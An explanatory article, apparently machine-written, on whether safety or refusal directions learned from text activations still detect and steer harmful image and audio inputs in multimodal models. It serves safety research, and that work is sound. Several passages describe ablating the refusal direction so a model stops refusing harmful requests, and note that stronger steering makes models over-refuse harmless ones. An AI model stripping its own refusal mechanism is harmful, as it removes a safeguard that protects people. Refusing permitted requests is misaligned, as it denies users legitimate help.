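# When safety directions learned from text transfer to images and audio

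## Safety directions and models that take more than text

A safety direction is a vector inside a language model that points roughly from harmless requests towards harmful ones. Researchers estimate it by giving the model a set of harmful written prompts and a set of harmless ones, then comparing the numbers the model computes for each set. They can use the vector to flag harmful requests, or add it to the model's internal numbers to make a refusal more likely. The technique was developed on chatbots that read only text. Many current models also accept photographs, video and speech, and a person can use any of these to ask for help with something dangerous. Whether a vector estimated from text also works on these inputs depends a good deal on how developers enabled the model to process images and sound.

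### From text model to multimodal model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and does arithmetic on these lists. It can therefore also take a picture as input, if something converts the picture into lists of the same length and inserts them into the sequence.

Most multimodal models use two added components to take in images. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A projector (also called a merger, adapter or connector) then maps those vectors into the language model's input space. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the projector in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, as a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into a single vector of the language model's width. *A failure of Imagination*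 (2026) reports that in the predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, the resulting vectors sit in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Qwen3-VL also adds image features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

The order of training matters more here than how the parts are connected. The Qwen Team started with a finished language model and kept it and the encoder frozen while training the projector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. The team then trained all the parts together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed text and image data. Audio models follow the same plan. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen audio encoder, a light adaptor and a large decoder that starts out as a text model. The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers of such systems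 typically freeze the language model or tune it only lightly to avoid damaging its command of language.

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests mostly through text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) points out that a multimodal model inherits its safety from the language model at its core and gets little safety training of its own on images. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that openly harmful text reliably triggers refusal-related activity, while risky combinations of image and text often fail to. Still, any refusal mechanism such a model has comes mostly from training on text, which is the main reason to expect that a direction found with text might also apply to images.

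Unified models, which use the same weights to interpret and produce images, weaken that expectation. In one common design, an image tokenizer converts pixels into discrete symbols, and a single network predicts the next symbol, whether it belongs to a sentence or a picture. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) examines models of this kind. Apple's *MANZANO* (2025) is a hybrid in which one language model predicts text and image tokens and a separate decoder generates the pixels. Unified models also typically extend a pretrained language model, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), but learning to generate images can alter the weights that carried the original safety training. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on a benchmark of 2,939 malicious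 requests and found that current unified models do not consistently preserve the safety alignment of the underlying language model. Because this finding is about behaviour, it does not establish whether the internal direction disappeared or survived but stopped reliably affecting the output.

Some newer models fall between the two designs. Qwen3.5 keeps a vision encoder, but its developers trained it natively on interleaved text, images and video, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Many current models, but not all, therefore learned text first and images later.

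### Activations and where to read them

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. It has a vector at every token position, and each layer adds to that vector first the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then the output of a small feed-forward network. An activation is this vector at one layer and one token position. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries.

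To find a safety direction, researchers have to choose a layer and a token position to read from. The usual position is the last token of the prompt. Chat software wraps the user's message in a template that ends with fixed markers for the start of the assistant's turn, so the last token is always the same. At that position, the model can attend to the entire request and is about to produce the first word of its reply.

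This choice is also convenient for multimodal models, because the final marker is a text token even when the request is a photograph. The photograph can influence the marker's activations only through attention. Researchers can therefore compare a written request with a pictured one using activations of the same token in the same role, though the sequences before it are very different.

The choice of token position also affects what the direction measures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. Activations at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or accept, so harmful requests it wrongly accepted sat among the harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness,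 regardless of whether the model then refused. A vector read at the last prompt token is therefore closer to a refusal direction (one that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers) than to a pure measure of harm, even if the researcher built it from prompts labelled harmful and harmless.

### Computing a difference of means

The standard recipe needs no training. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, run the model on each prompt, and record the activation $x(p)$ at the chosen layer and position. Average the activations within each set and subtract:

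$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p)$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat r = v/\lVert v\rVert$ in the same direction. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average, such as the chat template or the English language, but keeps any average difference, including accidental ones. If the harmful prompts happen to be longer than the harmless ones, some of $v$ will encode length.

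Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, and three harmful and three harmless prompts gave the values below. The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), so $v$ = (3, 4). Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The last column shows each prompt's score, which is its projection onto $\hat r$, calculated as 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second.

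| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Harmful C | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| Harmless A | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Harmless B | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Harmless C | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The idea that one such vector governs refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, they found a single difference-of-means direction that controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They acknowledged that their experiments did not settle whether the vector encodes refusal itself or something like harm or danger that leads to refusal.

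### Scoring, steering and ablation

Researchers put a direction to use in three ways, and a direction that serves for one of them may fail at another.

Scoring does not change the model. It computes the projection $s(x) = x \cdot \hat r$ and labels the input harmful if the score exceeds a threshold. In the example, the mean scores are 7 and 2, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 4.5. A new prompt with activation (4, 2) scores 4.0, just below the threshold, and passes as harmless. Detectors that read activations can work well on text. Zhao and colleagues built one that labels a request by the cluster its activation falls in. On the model Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts written in persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model.

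Steering changes the activations while the model runs by adding a multiple of the direction, giving $x' = x + \alpha \hat r$. With $\alpha = 5$, the new prompt moves from (4, 2) to (7, 6) and its score rises from 4 to 9, well into the harmful range, which in a real model would make a refusal more likely. The strength $\alpha$ has no natural scale. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, settled on 100 for one 9-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for another of 8 billion. They also found that stronger steering raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a persistent drawback of the method. One remedy is to make the amount added proportional to the input's score, as D'Incà and colleagues do, but any error in the score then carries over into the steering.

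Ablation removes the direction: $x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$. The prompt at (4, 2) moves to (1.6, −1.2), where its score is exactly zero, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and token position, since a later layer could otherwise add the component back. Here, ablation tests whether the direction causes refusals. If refusals persist after ablation, the model does not depend on that direction to produce them, even if the direction sorts prompts neatly. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work in which directions found by training a classifier on activations had no causal effect on behaviours including refusal. Careful experiments also include a control that applies the same intervention with a random direction of equal size, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

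### How well the single direction has held up

Later work has kept the basic effect and complicated the geometry. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions, in which every vector controls refusal, as well as several directions that work independently of one another. (Being at right angles turned out not to guarantee independence, since intervening on one vector can still alter another's role further up the stack.)

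Joad and colleagues examined the same issue by comparing prompts, computing separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In the model they studied in most detail, typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Ablating the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond its abilities.

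*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one model that reasons in writing before it answers, refusal depends on the chain of thought as well as on the activations. Steering had less effect while the chain of thought stayed fixed.

If many directions can produce a refusal, a direction learned from text can be useful for steering a model on images even if it isn't exactly the right one. Scoring requires a closer match, because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5 can rank the same inputs quite differently. When a text direction fails on images, the problem may be limited to that vector, and the rest of the model's refusal mechanism may still work.

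### Why borrow a direction from text

An alternative is to compute the direction from harmful pictures or recordings, but these are hard to get. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) list the obstacles in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, which describes a moderation model from the chipmaker NVIDIA: the material can harm the people who label it, labelling needs trained reviewers and costs more than ordinary annotation, and images of real people or regulated content may carry restrictions on sharing. They add that older image safety sets rely heavily on synthetic pictures, which are often blurry and low-resolution.

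The imbalance shows in the training data that Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) assembled for *OmniGuard*, a moderation model for text, images, video and audio. The data include about 149,000 text samples and about 14,700 images, counting safe and unsafe examples together. Of the roughly 23,600 audio clips, 10,000 are written prompts read aloud by a speech synthesiser. More than 51,000 of the roughly 60,000 video clips come from a single collection of AI-generated footage.

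A difference of means needs very few examples. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per class, and finding 32 harmful photographs is feasible for a single category of harm. But directions differ between categories, so each category needs its own set, and for some categories holding the images may be unlawful. Each set also needs harmless images that match the harmful ones in everything except harm, or the subtraction will pick up lighting, image quality or image-generator artifacts. Choosing the layer and the threshold takes further examples. All of this is easy with text, where D'Incà and colleagues took both of their prompt sets from existing datasets.

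Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers applied to data unlike their training data. In its terms, written prompts are the source and images, video or audio are the target. The vector is set from the source, and usually the threshold and steering strength are too, but the source doesn't determine where the target's activations fall. From the six written prompts in the table, we can't tell where a photograph of the same request would land in that plane, or whether harmful and harmless photographs would differ along the same line. Under what conditions does a direction estimated only on text still separate harmful from harmless inputs in the target, and still move the model towards refusal when added there?

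## What it means for a direction to stay valid

A claim that a text direction "works" on images can mean any of four things. The scores may still rank harmful images above harmless ones. The threshold chosen on text may still separate the two. Adding the vector may still make the model more likely to refuse. Or the text direction may point the same way as a direction estimated from images. Each has its own test, though evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all four.

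### Four tests

Separability is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful image scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and AUROC measures it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to every score or doubling every score doesn't change it.

The threshold test uses the actual values of the scores. If a developer set the threshold at 4.5 on text, the test measures how many harmful images and how many harmless images score above 4.5. These two numbers determine whether a detector that blocks requests automatically works.

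Steering needs no scores at all. The experimenter compares refusals on images with and without the vector, ideally alongside a random control.

To measure the angle, the experimenter estimates a second direction from harmful and harmless images and computes its cosine with the text direction. No application uses this number for its own sake. Researchers compute it because they hope it can stand in for the other three, and that hope is only partly justified.

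### A shift and a collapse

Suppose the text scores follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on +2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, with equal numbers of each. The natural threshold is 0. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless score is then also normal, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_H - m_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

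Here $m_H$ and $m_B$ are the mean scores of harmful and harmless inputs, $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On text, this gives $\Phi(4/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.998.

In Case A, both means are 3 lower for images, at −1 and −5. The gap between them is still 4, so AUROC is still 0.998. But most harmful images now score below 0, so the detector passes them as harmless. In Case B, the midpoint between the means stays at 0, but the means move closer together, to +0.5 and −0.5, so the two distributions largely overlap.

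| | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught at threshold 0 | Harmless inputs flagged at threshold 0 | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.998 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Case A | 0.998 | 16% | 0% | 58% | 98% |
| Case B | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |

In Case A, moving the threshold to −3 makes the detector work as well on images as it did on text, even though its accuracy at the old threshold is lower than in Case B. In Case B, the old threshold is already the best one available. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless inputs, the detector catches about 99% of harmful prompts on text, about 99% of harmful images in Case A, and 26% in Case B.

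The sign of the shift also matters. If images had raised both means by 3, the detector would have caught every harmful image and flagged 84% of the harmless ones. Accuracy would again have been 58%, but users would have complained about over-refusal.

Case B has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. The model may fail to detect the harm in the pictures, so that harmful and harmless images produce similar activations along every direction. Or the difference may be as large as on text but point elsewhere. If harmful and harmless images differ by a vector of length 4 whose cosine with the text direction is 0.25, the gap along the text direction is 4 × 0.25 = 1, as in Case B. A direction estimated from images could still reach an AUROC of 0.998. Finally, the means may stay at +2 and −2 while the spread quadruples. AUROC depends only on the ratio of gap to spread, so it would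 fall to 0.76 even if the text and image directions had a cosine of 1.

### Both failures in a real detector

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in linear classifiers trained on the activations of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. The experiments changed the wording of the request or the test set, not the modality, so they show how easily the classifiers' scores change but don't measure transfer from text to images.

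To produce a shift, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with their accompanying requests, froze it, then either replaced each request with neutral filler of the same length or swapped requests between pictures. The classifier's scores moved by 0.26 to 1.86 standard deviations, and 6% to 32% of its decisions flipped. Classifiers retrained without the real requests usually ranked the inputs at least as well, so on these test sets the wording added no measurable information about the label beyond what was already in the picture. Zhang and colleagues attribute the flips to a change in the average activation that moved scores across the threshold, which is the mechanism of Case A.

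When a classifier trained on one safety benchmark was applied to another, its AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Recalibrating the threshold can't fix this, because the scores no longer reliably rank hazards above harmless inputs.

A classifier can reach a high AUROC without detecting whether an image is safe. On VLGuard, a public set of safe and unsafe images, a classifier given only coarse colour statistics separated the labels with an AUROC of 0.989. On another set, where each photograph came with one benign and one harmful request, a classifier given a blank grey image in place of the photograph reached 0.96. Shortcuts in the wording are a particular problem for text directions because many image safety tests include a written question. If the wording gives away the label, a text direction can separate the set without using the image, so even a near-perfect AUROC would not show that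 the direction transfers.

The control experiment pairs safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe something and requests to act on it. For example, describing spoiled food and serving fresh food are both harmless, but serving spoiled food is not. Only one of the four combinations in each group is unsafe, and a rule that uses only the picture or only the wording can rank it first in at most half of the groups. Classifiers trained on intermediate activations ranked the unsafe combination first in 96% of groups for Qwen3-VL and 93% for SmolVLM2. The activations therefore contained the information needed to identify it, even though a classifier trained on one benchmark often failed on the next.

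### Emotion vectors that disagree on direction

Some of the evidence on angle and steering comes from research outside safety. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, estimated vectors for six emotions in three vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters each. They used three sets of stories written to convey an emotion and four sets of images (two of real faces, one of synthetic portraits and one of synthetic scenes). Their method is close to a difference of means. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the story or image, subtracted the average for all six emotions, and removed the main directions along which neutral material varies.

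Text and image vectors for the same emotion had an average cosine of 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the model and the sources. This is well above chance, since two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. It is generally lower than the cosines within a single modality, which were 0.60 to 0.71 for vectors from different sets of stories and 0.30 to 0.68 for vectors from different sets of images. However, some pairs of image sets agreed no better than the closest pair of text and image sets, so a cosine far below 1 does not prove that the difference in modality is the cause.

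Xing and colleagues then showed each model photographs of faces and added an emotion vector, scaled to half the length of the average activation, at every image token. They measured how much this raised the log-probability of that emotion. The table compares vectors from one set of stories with vectors estimated from the face photographs.

| Model | Face dataset | Cosine of text and image vectors | Effect of text vector | Effect of image vector |
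|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | RAF-DB | 0.24 | +6.07 | +5.34 |
| Qwen3-VL | AffectNet | 0.25 | +4.77 | +4.96 |
| InternVL3.5 | RAF-DB | 0.23 | +2.40 | +1.88 |
| InternVL3.5 | AffectNet | 0.24 | +1.88 | +2.19 |
| Ministral-3 | RAF-DB | 0.19 | +1.33 | +1.25 |
| Ministral-3 | AffectNet | 0.20 | +1.20 | +1.29 |

The text vectors steered about as well as the image vectors. On one of the two datasets, they steered slightly better in all three models. Random vectors of the same length raised the log-probability by no more than 0.25 in Qwen3-VL. The effect was also specific, since competing emotions became less likely.

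Two vectors that point in mostly different directions can have the same effect on a model if they share the part that influences its output. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of this shared part, with length 0.49, and a private part that has no influence. If the two private parts are at right angles, the cosine between the vectors is 0.49², or 0.24, yet both affect the output equally. If instead only the component along the image vector mattered, the text vector would act like the image vector at about a quarter of its strength. Cutting the image vector in Qwen3-VL to a fifth of its strength reduced its effect on RAF-DB from 5.34 to 1.85, so the text vector's effect should have been near 2, but it was 6.07.

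Another experiment supports the division into shared and private parts. Xing and colleagues combined the vectors from all models and sources into a small subspace that captures what they have in common, then split each Qwen3-VL vector into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. The inside part steered slightly better than the whole vector, while the outside part had almost no effect on steering. The average cosine between a vector and its inside part was only about 0.6, so more than half of a typical vector's squared length was in the outside part.

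A transferred direction must, however, overlap somewhat with the native one, or there must be some way to translate between the two. Vectors taken from Ministral-3 and inserted unchanged into Qwen3-VL had a cosine of about zero with the native vectors and almost no effect. They began to work after the experimenters fitted a rotation between the two models' activations on ordinary photographs.

A text vector that steers well may still be a poor detector of emotion in photographs. Its private part does nothing when added, but it still contributes to every score. If images vary along that part for reasons unrelated to emotion, the variation adds noise to the scores. In Case B, a cosine of 0.25 lowered AUROC from 0.998 to 0.76, while a similar cosine here barely weakened the steering.

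### Steering across text and image generation

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), Zeng, Subramani and colleagues ran a comparable test on three unified models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). They covered eight concepts, each with two poles, such as happy and sad or near and far. For each concept, they built 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word or phrase, and 100 pairs of images edited towards opposite poles. They then averaged the differences within pairs to get one text vector and one image vector for each concept at each layer.

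They then added each vector during text and image generation at a range of strengths, using 20 neutral prompts per concept. A language model judge saw the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and picked the one that showed more of a given pole. The area under the curve of the judge's success rate against steering strength summarises how well a vector steers. Recovery is this area for the transferred vector divided by the area for a vector estimated in the modality of the output, so at 100% a text vector steers images as well as an image vector does.

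In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84% for text vectors applied to images and 74% for image vectors applied to text. Recovery varied a good deal around these averages.

| Concept | Cosine of text and image vectors | Recovery into images | Recovery into text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 100% | 47% |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 105% | 99% |
| Age | 0.31 | 129% | 74% |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 94% | 92% |
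| Chaos | 0.14 | 77% | 90% |
| Depth (near or far) | 0.03 | 85% | 96% |
| Size | −0.02 | 73% | 18% |
| Left or right | −0.02 | 7% | no usable baseline |

Left–right position is the clear failure, and without it the average recovery into images would be about 95%. But it is a poor example of failed transfer, because the text vector for left and right barely steered UniAR's text either. One figure is missing from the table for the same reason, since recovery is meaningless when the baseline vector doesn't work. A safety direction needs the same check. If adding it doesn't raise refusals on written prompts, its failure on photographs isn't evidence of a problem with transfer to images.

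In this small sample, directions with a clearly positive cosine transferred well to images, while transfer for those with a cosine near zero ranged from 7% to 85%. The evidence for transfer without alignment is strongest for depth. It is weaker for size, because a second measure, based on visual similarity, did not detect a change in UniAR's images when Zeng and colleagues applied the text vector for size.

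Across all three models, excluding left–right, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was a moderate 0.38. For text vectors steering images, it was 0.76 in UniAR but slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid. Zeng and colleagues note that the correlation appeared where the baseline vector was strong enough to make recovery a reliable ratio. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the image vectors steered images weakly, which probably explains why text vectors there had an average recovery above 100%. Text vectors for emotion steered Emu3.5's images well despite a cosine of only 0.09.

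Recovery also doesn't measure whether a steering strength transfers. It compares each vector over the range of strengths that vector tolerates, and those ranges differ widely. To steer images in UniAR, the experimenters used strengths of up to 10 for image vectors and 15 for text vectors. In Emu3.5, the limits were 1.5 for image vectors and 5 for text vectors. For steering UniAR's text, the limit was 100. Each range ended just beyond the point where outputs began to break down, so a strength tuned on text would have ruined the images. Like a threshold, a steering strength tuned on the source can fail on the target even when the direction still works there.

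The geometry in these models also partly resembles Case A. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Text and images occupy separate regions, and the difference between happy and sad points in a similar direction in each. A difference of means cancels any offset shared by both classes, so neither the cosine nor the steering vector reflects how far apart the regions are. The offset does affect a threshold, because the part of it that lies along the direction is added to every score.

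### Text vectors that improve visual answers

Text vectors can also make a model more accurate on questions about images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) took vectors from the text-only language models underlying several multimodal models, before these had learned to process images, and added them inside the multimodal versions. Vectors computed as a difference of means raised accuracy in CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, by up to 7.3% on spatial relations and up to 3.3% on counting. On CLEVR, another image set, the gain in counting reached 34.2%.

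These are best cases, and the gains in accuracy do not show whether scores along the same vectors would sort images. They do show that directions can still work after a text model is trained to be multimodal, as a refusal direction learned from text would have to. They are also consistent with the failure of left and right in UniAR, because a vector for spatial relations in general can help a model use positions it has already encoded, even if the vector contains nothing that distinguishes left from right.

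### Why the best direction for reading can differ from the best for steering

Even within a single modality, the direction that separates two classes best may not be the one that changes the model's behaviour most. The reason lies in the spread of the activations. Write $\Delta\mu$ for the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance within each class, which records how widely activations vary in every direction and how those variations go together. The direction with the largest gap relative to its spread is the Fisher discriminant:

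$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

If activations vary equally in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $w$ is the mean difference, up to scale. Otherwise, the discriminant gives less weight to directions in which activations vary more.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 in each. Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The mean difference weights the entries equally and, with normal distributions, gives an AUROC of 0.81. The discriminant gives the first entry nine times the weight of the second and reaches 0.93. But if the model's refusals depend equally on both entries, a push along the discriminant has only 78% of the effect of a push of the same length along the mean difference. The noise in the second entry makes it less useful for classifying prompts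 but no less useful for steering.

Correlated noise between entries can widen the gap further. A classifier may give weight to an entry in which the classes don't differ, because subtracting it cancels noise it shares with a more informative entry. Adding the classifier's direction to the activations then wastes part of the change on that entry, which has nothing to do with harm.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this difference on text in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions running from a regularised discriminant to the mean difference, and used each to classify texts and to steer the models. Because stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

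For truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the best classifier had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them did better still. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for both tasks. They repeated the comparison at other layers, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for classification.

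In audio, too, a direction that can be used to detect harmful inputs may have little effect on refusal. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) reports an early layer in an audio model where the direction's scores separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly, but ablating the direction barely changed the model's leaning towards refusal.

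Safety directions are usually mean differences, which puts them at the steering end of Sadeghi and Becker's series. A mean difference may be a mediocre detector even on text, so an AUROC of 0.80 on images indicates a loss in transfer only if the same vector scores higher on written prompts.

Replacing the mean difference with the discriminant would improve detection on text but would add another way for transfer to fail. In the two-entry example, suppose the mean difference is the same on images but the variances are swapped, so that the first entry is now the noisy one. The mean difference still has an AUROC of 0.81. The discriminant computed on text drops from 0.93 to 0.70 because it relies almost entirely on the first entry.

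## What divergence bounds say about a text direction

Cases A and B were easy to analyse because we knew which images were harmful and where their scores fell. A developer who wants to use a text direction on images usually has labelled prompts and many unlabelled images. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the standard result on what such data can show, which is an upper limit on a classifier's error on the target. This limit is relevant to the threshold test, but it does not cover AUROC, and steering needs a separate argument.

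### The three terms

Let $h$ be a classifier that labels each input harmful or harmless, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear classifiers. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the share of source and target inputs that $h$ labels wrongly. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

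The first term is the error on text, which the developer can measure. The second is a divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions look to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Take any two of these classifiers and compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{S}[h\ne h'] - \Pr_{T}[h\ne h']\Big|$$

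Half the divergence therefore lies between 0 and 1. Computing it takes no labels, because it depends only on whether two classifiers agree. The third term, the joint error, is the lowest total error that a single classifier in the class can achieve on both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$, and write $\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$ for the share of target inputs on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. If $h$ mislabels an image, then either $h^*$ also mislabels it or the two disagree, so

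$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

By the definition of the divergence, moving from target to source changes the rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence:

$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)$$

Finally, two classifiers can disagree on a prompt only if one of them is wrong about it, so $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, where $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

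### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Finding the pair of classifiers with the largest gap is computationally intractable for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use a substitute. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, whatever its content, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$ on equal numbers of each, the estimate is

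$$\hat d = 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

The estimate is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is perfect. Even the best classifier in the class measures only the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which compares how often single classifiers label inputs "harmful" in each domain and is never larger than the divergence in the bound. The trained classifier may not be the best one, so the estimate can be lower still. A high estimate therefore shows that the bound is useless, but a low one doesn't show that the target error is small.

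Ben-David and colleagues tested the estimate on Amazon reviews by training a sentiment classifier on reviews of one kind of product and testing it on clothing reviews. Sources that were easier to distinguish from clothing reviews produced higher errors, so the estimate ranked them sensibly. But it didn't give a useful numerical bound for books or DVDs. The distance term alone was well above 0.5 for both, and with balanced classes, giving every review the same label produces an error of only 0.5.

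The same arithmetic gives a standard that is hard to meet for text and images. Half the estimated divergence is $1-2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the domain classifier's error rate, so it falls below 0.5 only if the classifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time. At 95% accuracy, it is 0.9.

### Why the bound is empty for all linear classifiers

Linear classifiers can often separate text from images perfectly. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, took 200 pairs of images and captions, sampled one image token and one caption token from each, and trained a linear classifier on their embeddings. It made no errors under cross-validation in any model or dataset they tried. Half the divergence is then 1, so the upper bound on the error for images is at least 1, which holds for any classifier because error can't exceed 1.

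This measurement comes from the input to the language model, where images and text have not yet mixed. Researchers usually read safety directions much later, at the last prompt token, where the domains could be harder to tell apart. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports that image and text activations stay nearly at right angles in Chameleon, which generates both images and text, but become more alike with depth in LLaVA, which outputs only text. But *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found that inputs with and without an image were still clearly separated at layer 15 of a vision-language model.

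More data would not rescue the bound. With a finite number of unlabelled inputs, it needs an extra term that depends on the complexity of the class:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs from each modality, $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on activations with 4,096 entries, $d$ is 4,097. With a million activations from each modality and $\delta$ = 0.05, this term is about 1.4, so the bound would rule out no error rate even if text and images were indistinguishable.

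Transfer can still work when the bound is empty, because the supremum runs over every direction, including those at right angles to the text direction. Take the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) from the example with six prompts, and suppose that every request moves by (−8, 6) when it arrives as a picture. Harmful A goes from (4, 5) to (−4, 11), ten units away, and a linear classifier can easily tell pictures from text. Harmful A's score is still 6.4, though, because the move is at right angles to the text direction. The same holds for every other request, so the detector makes the same decisions on pictures as on text.

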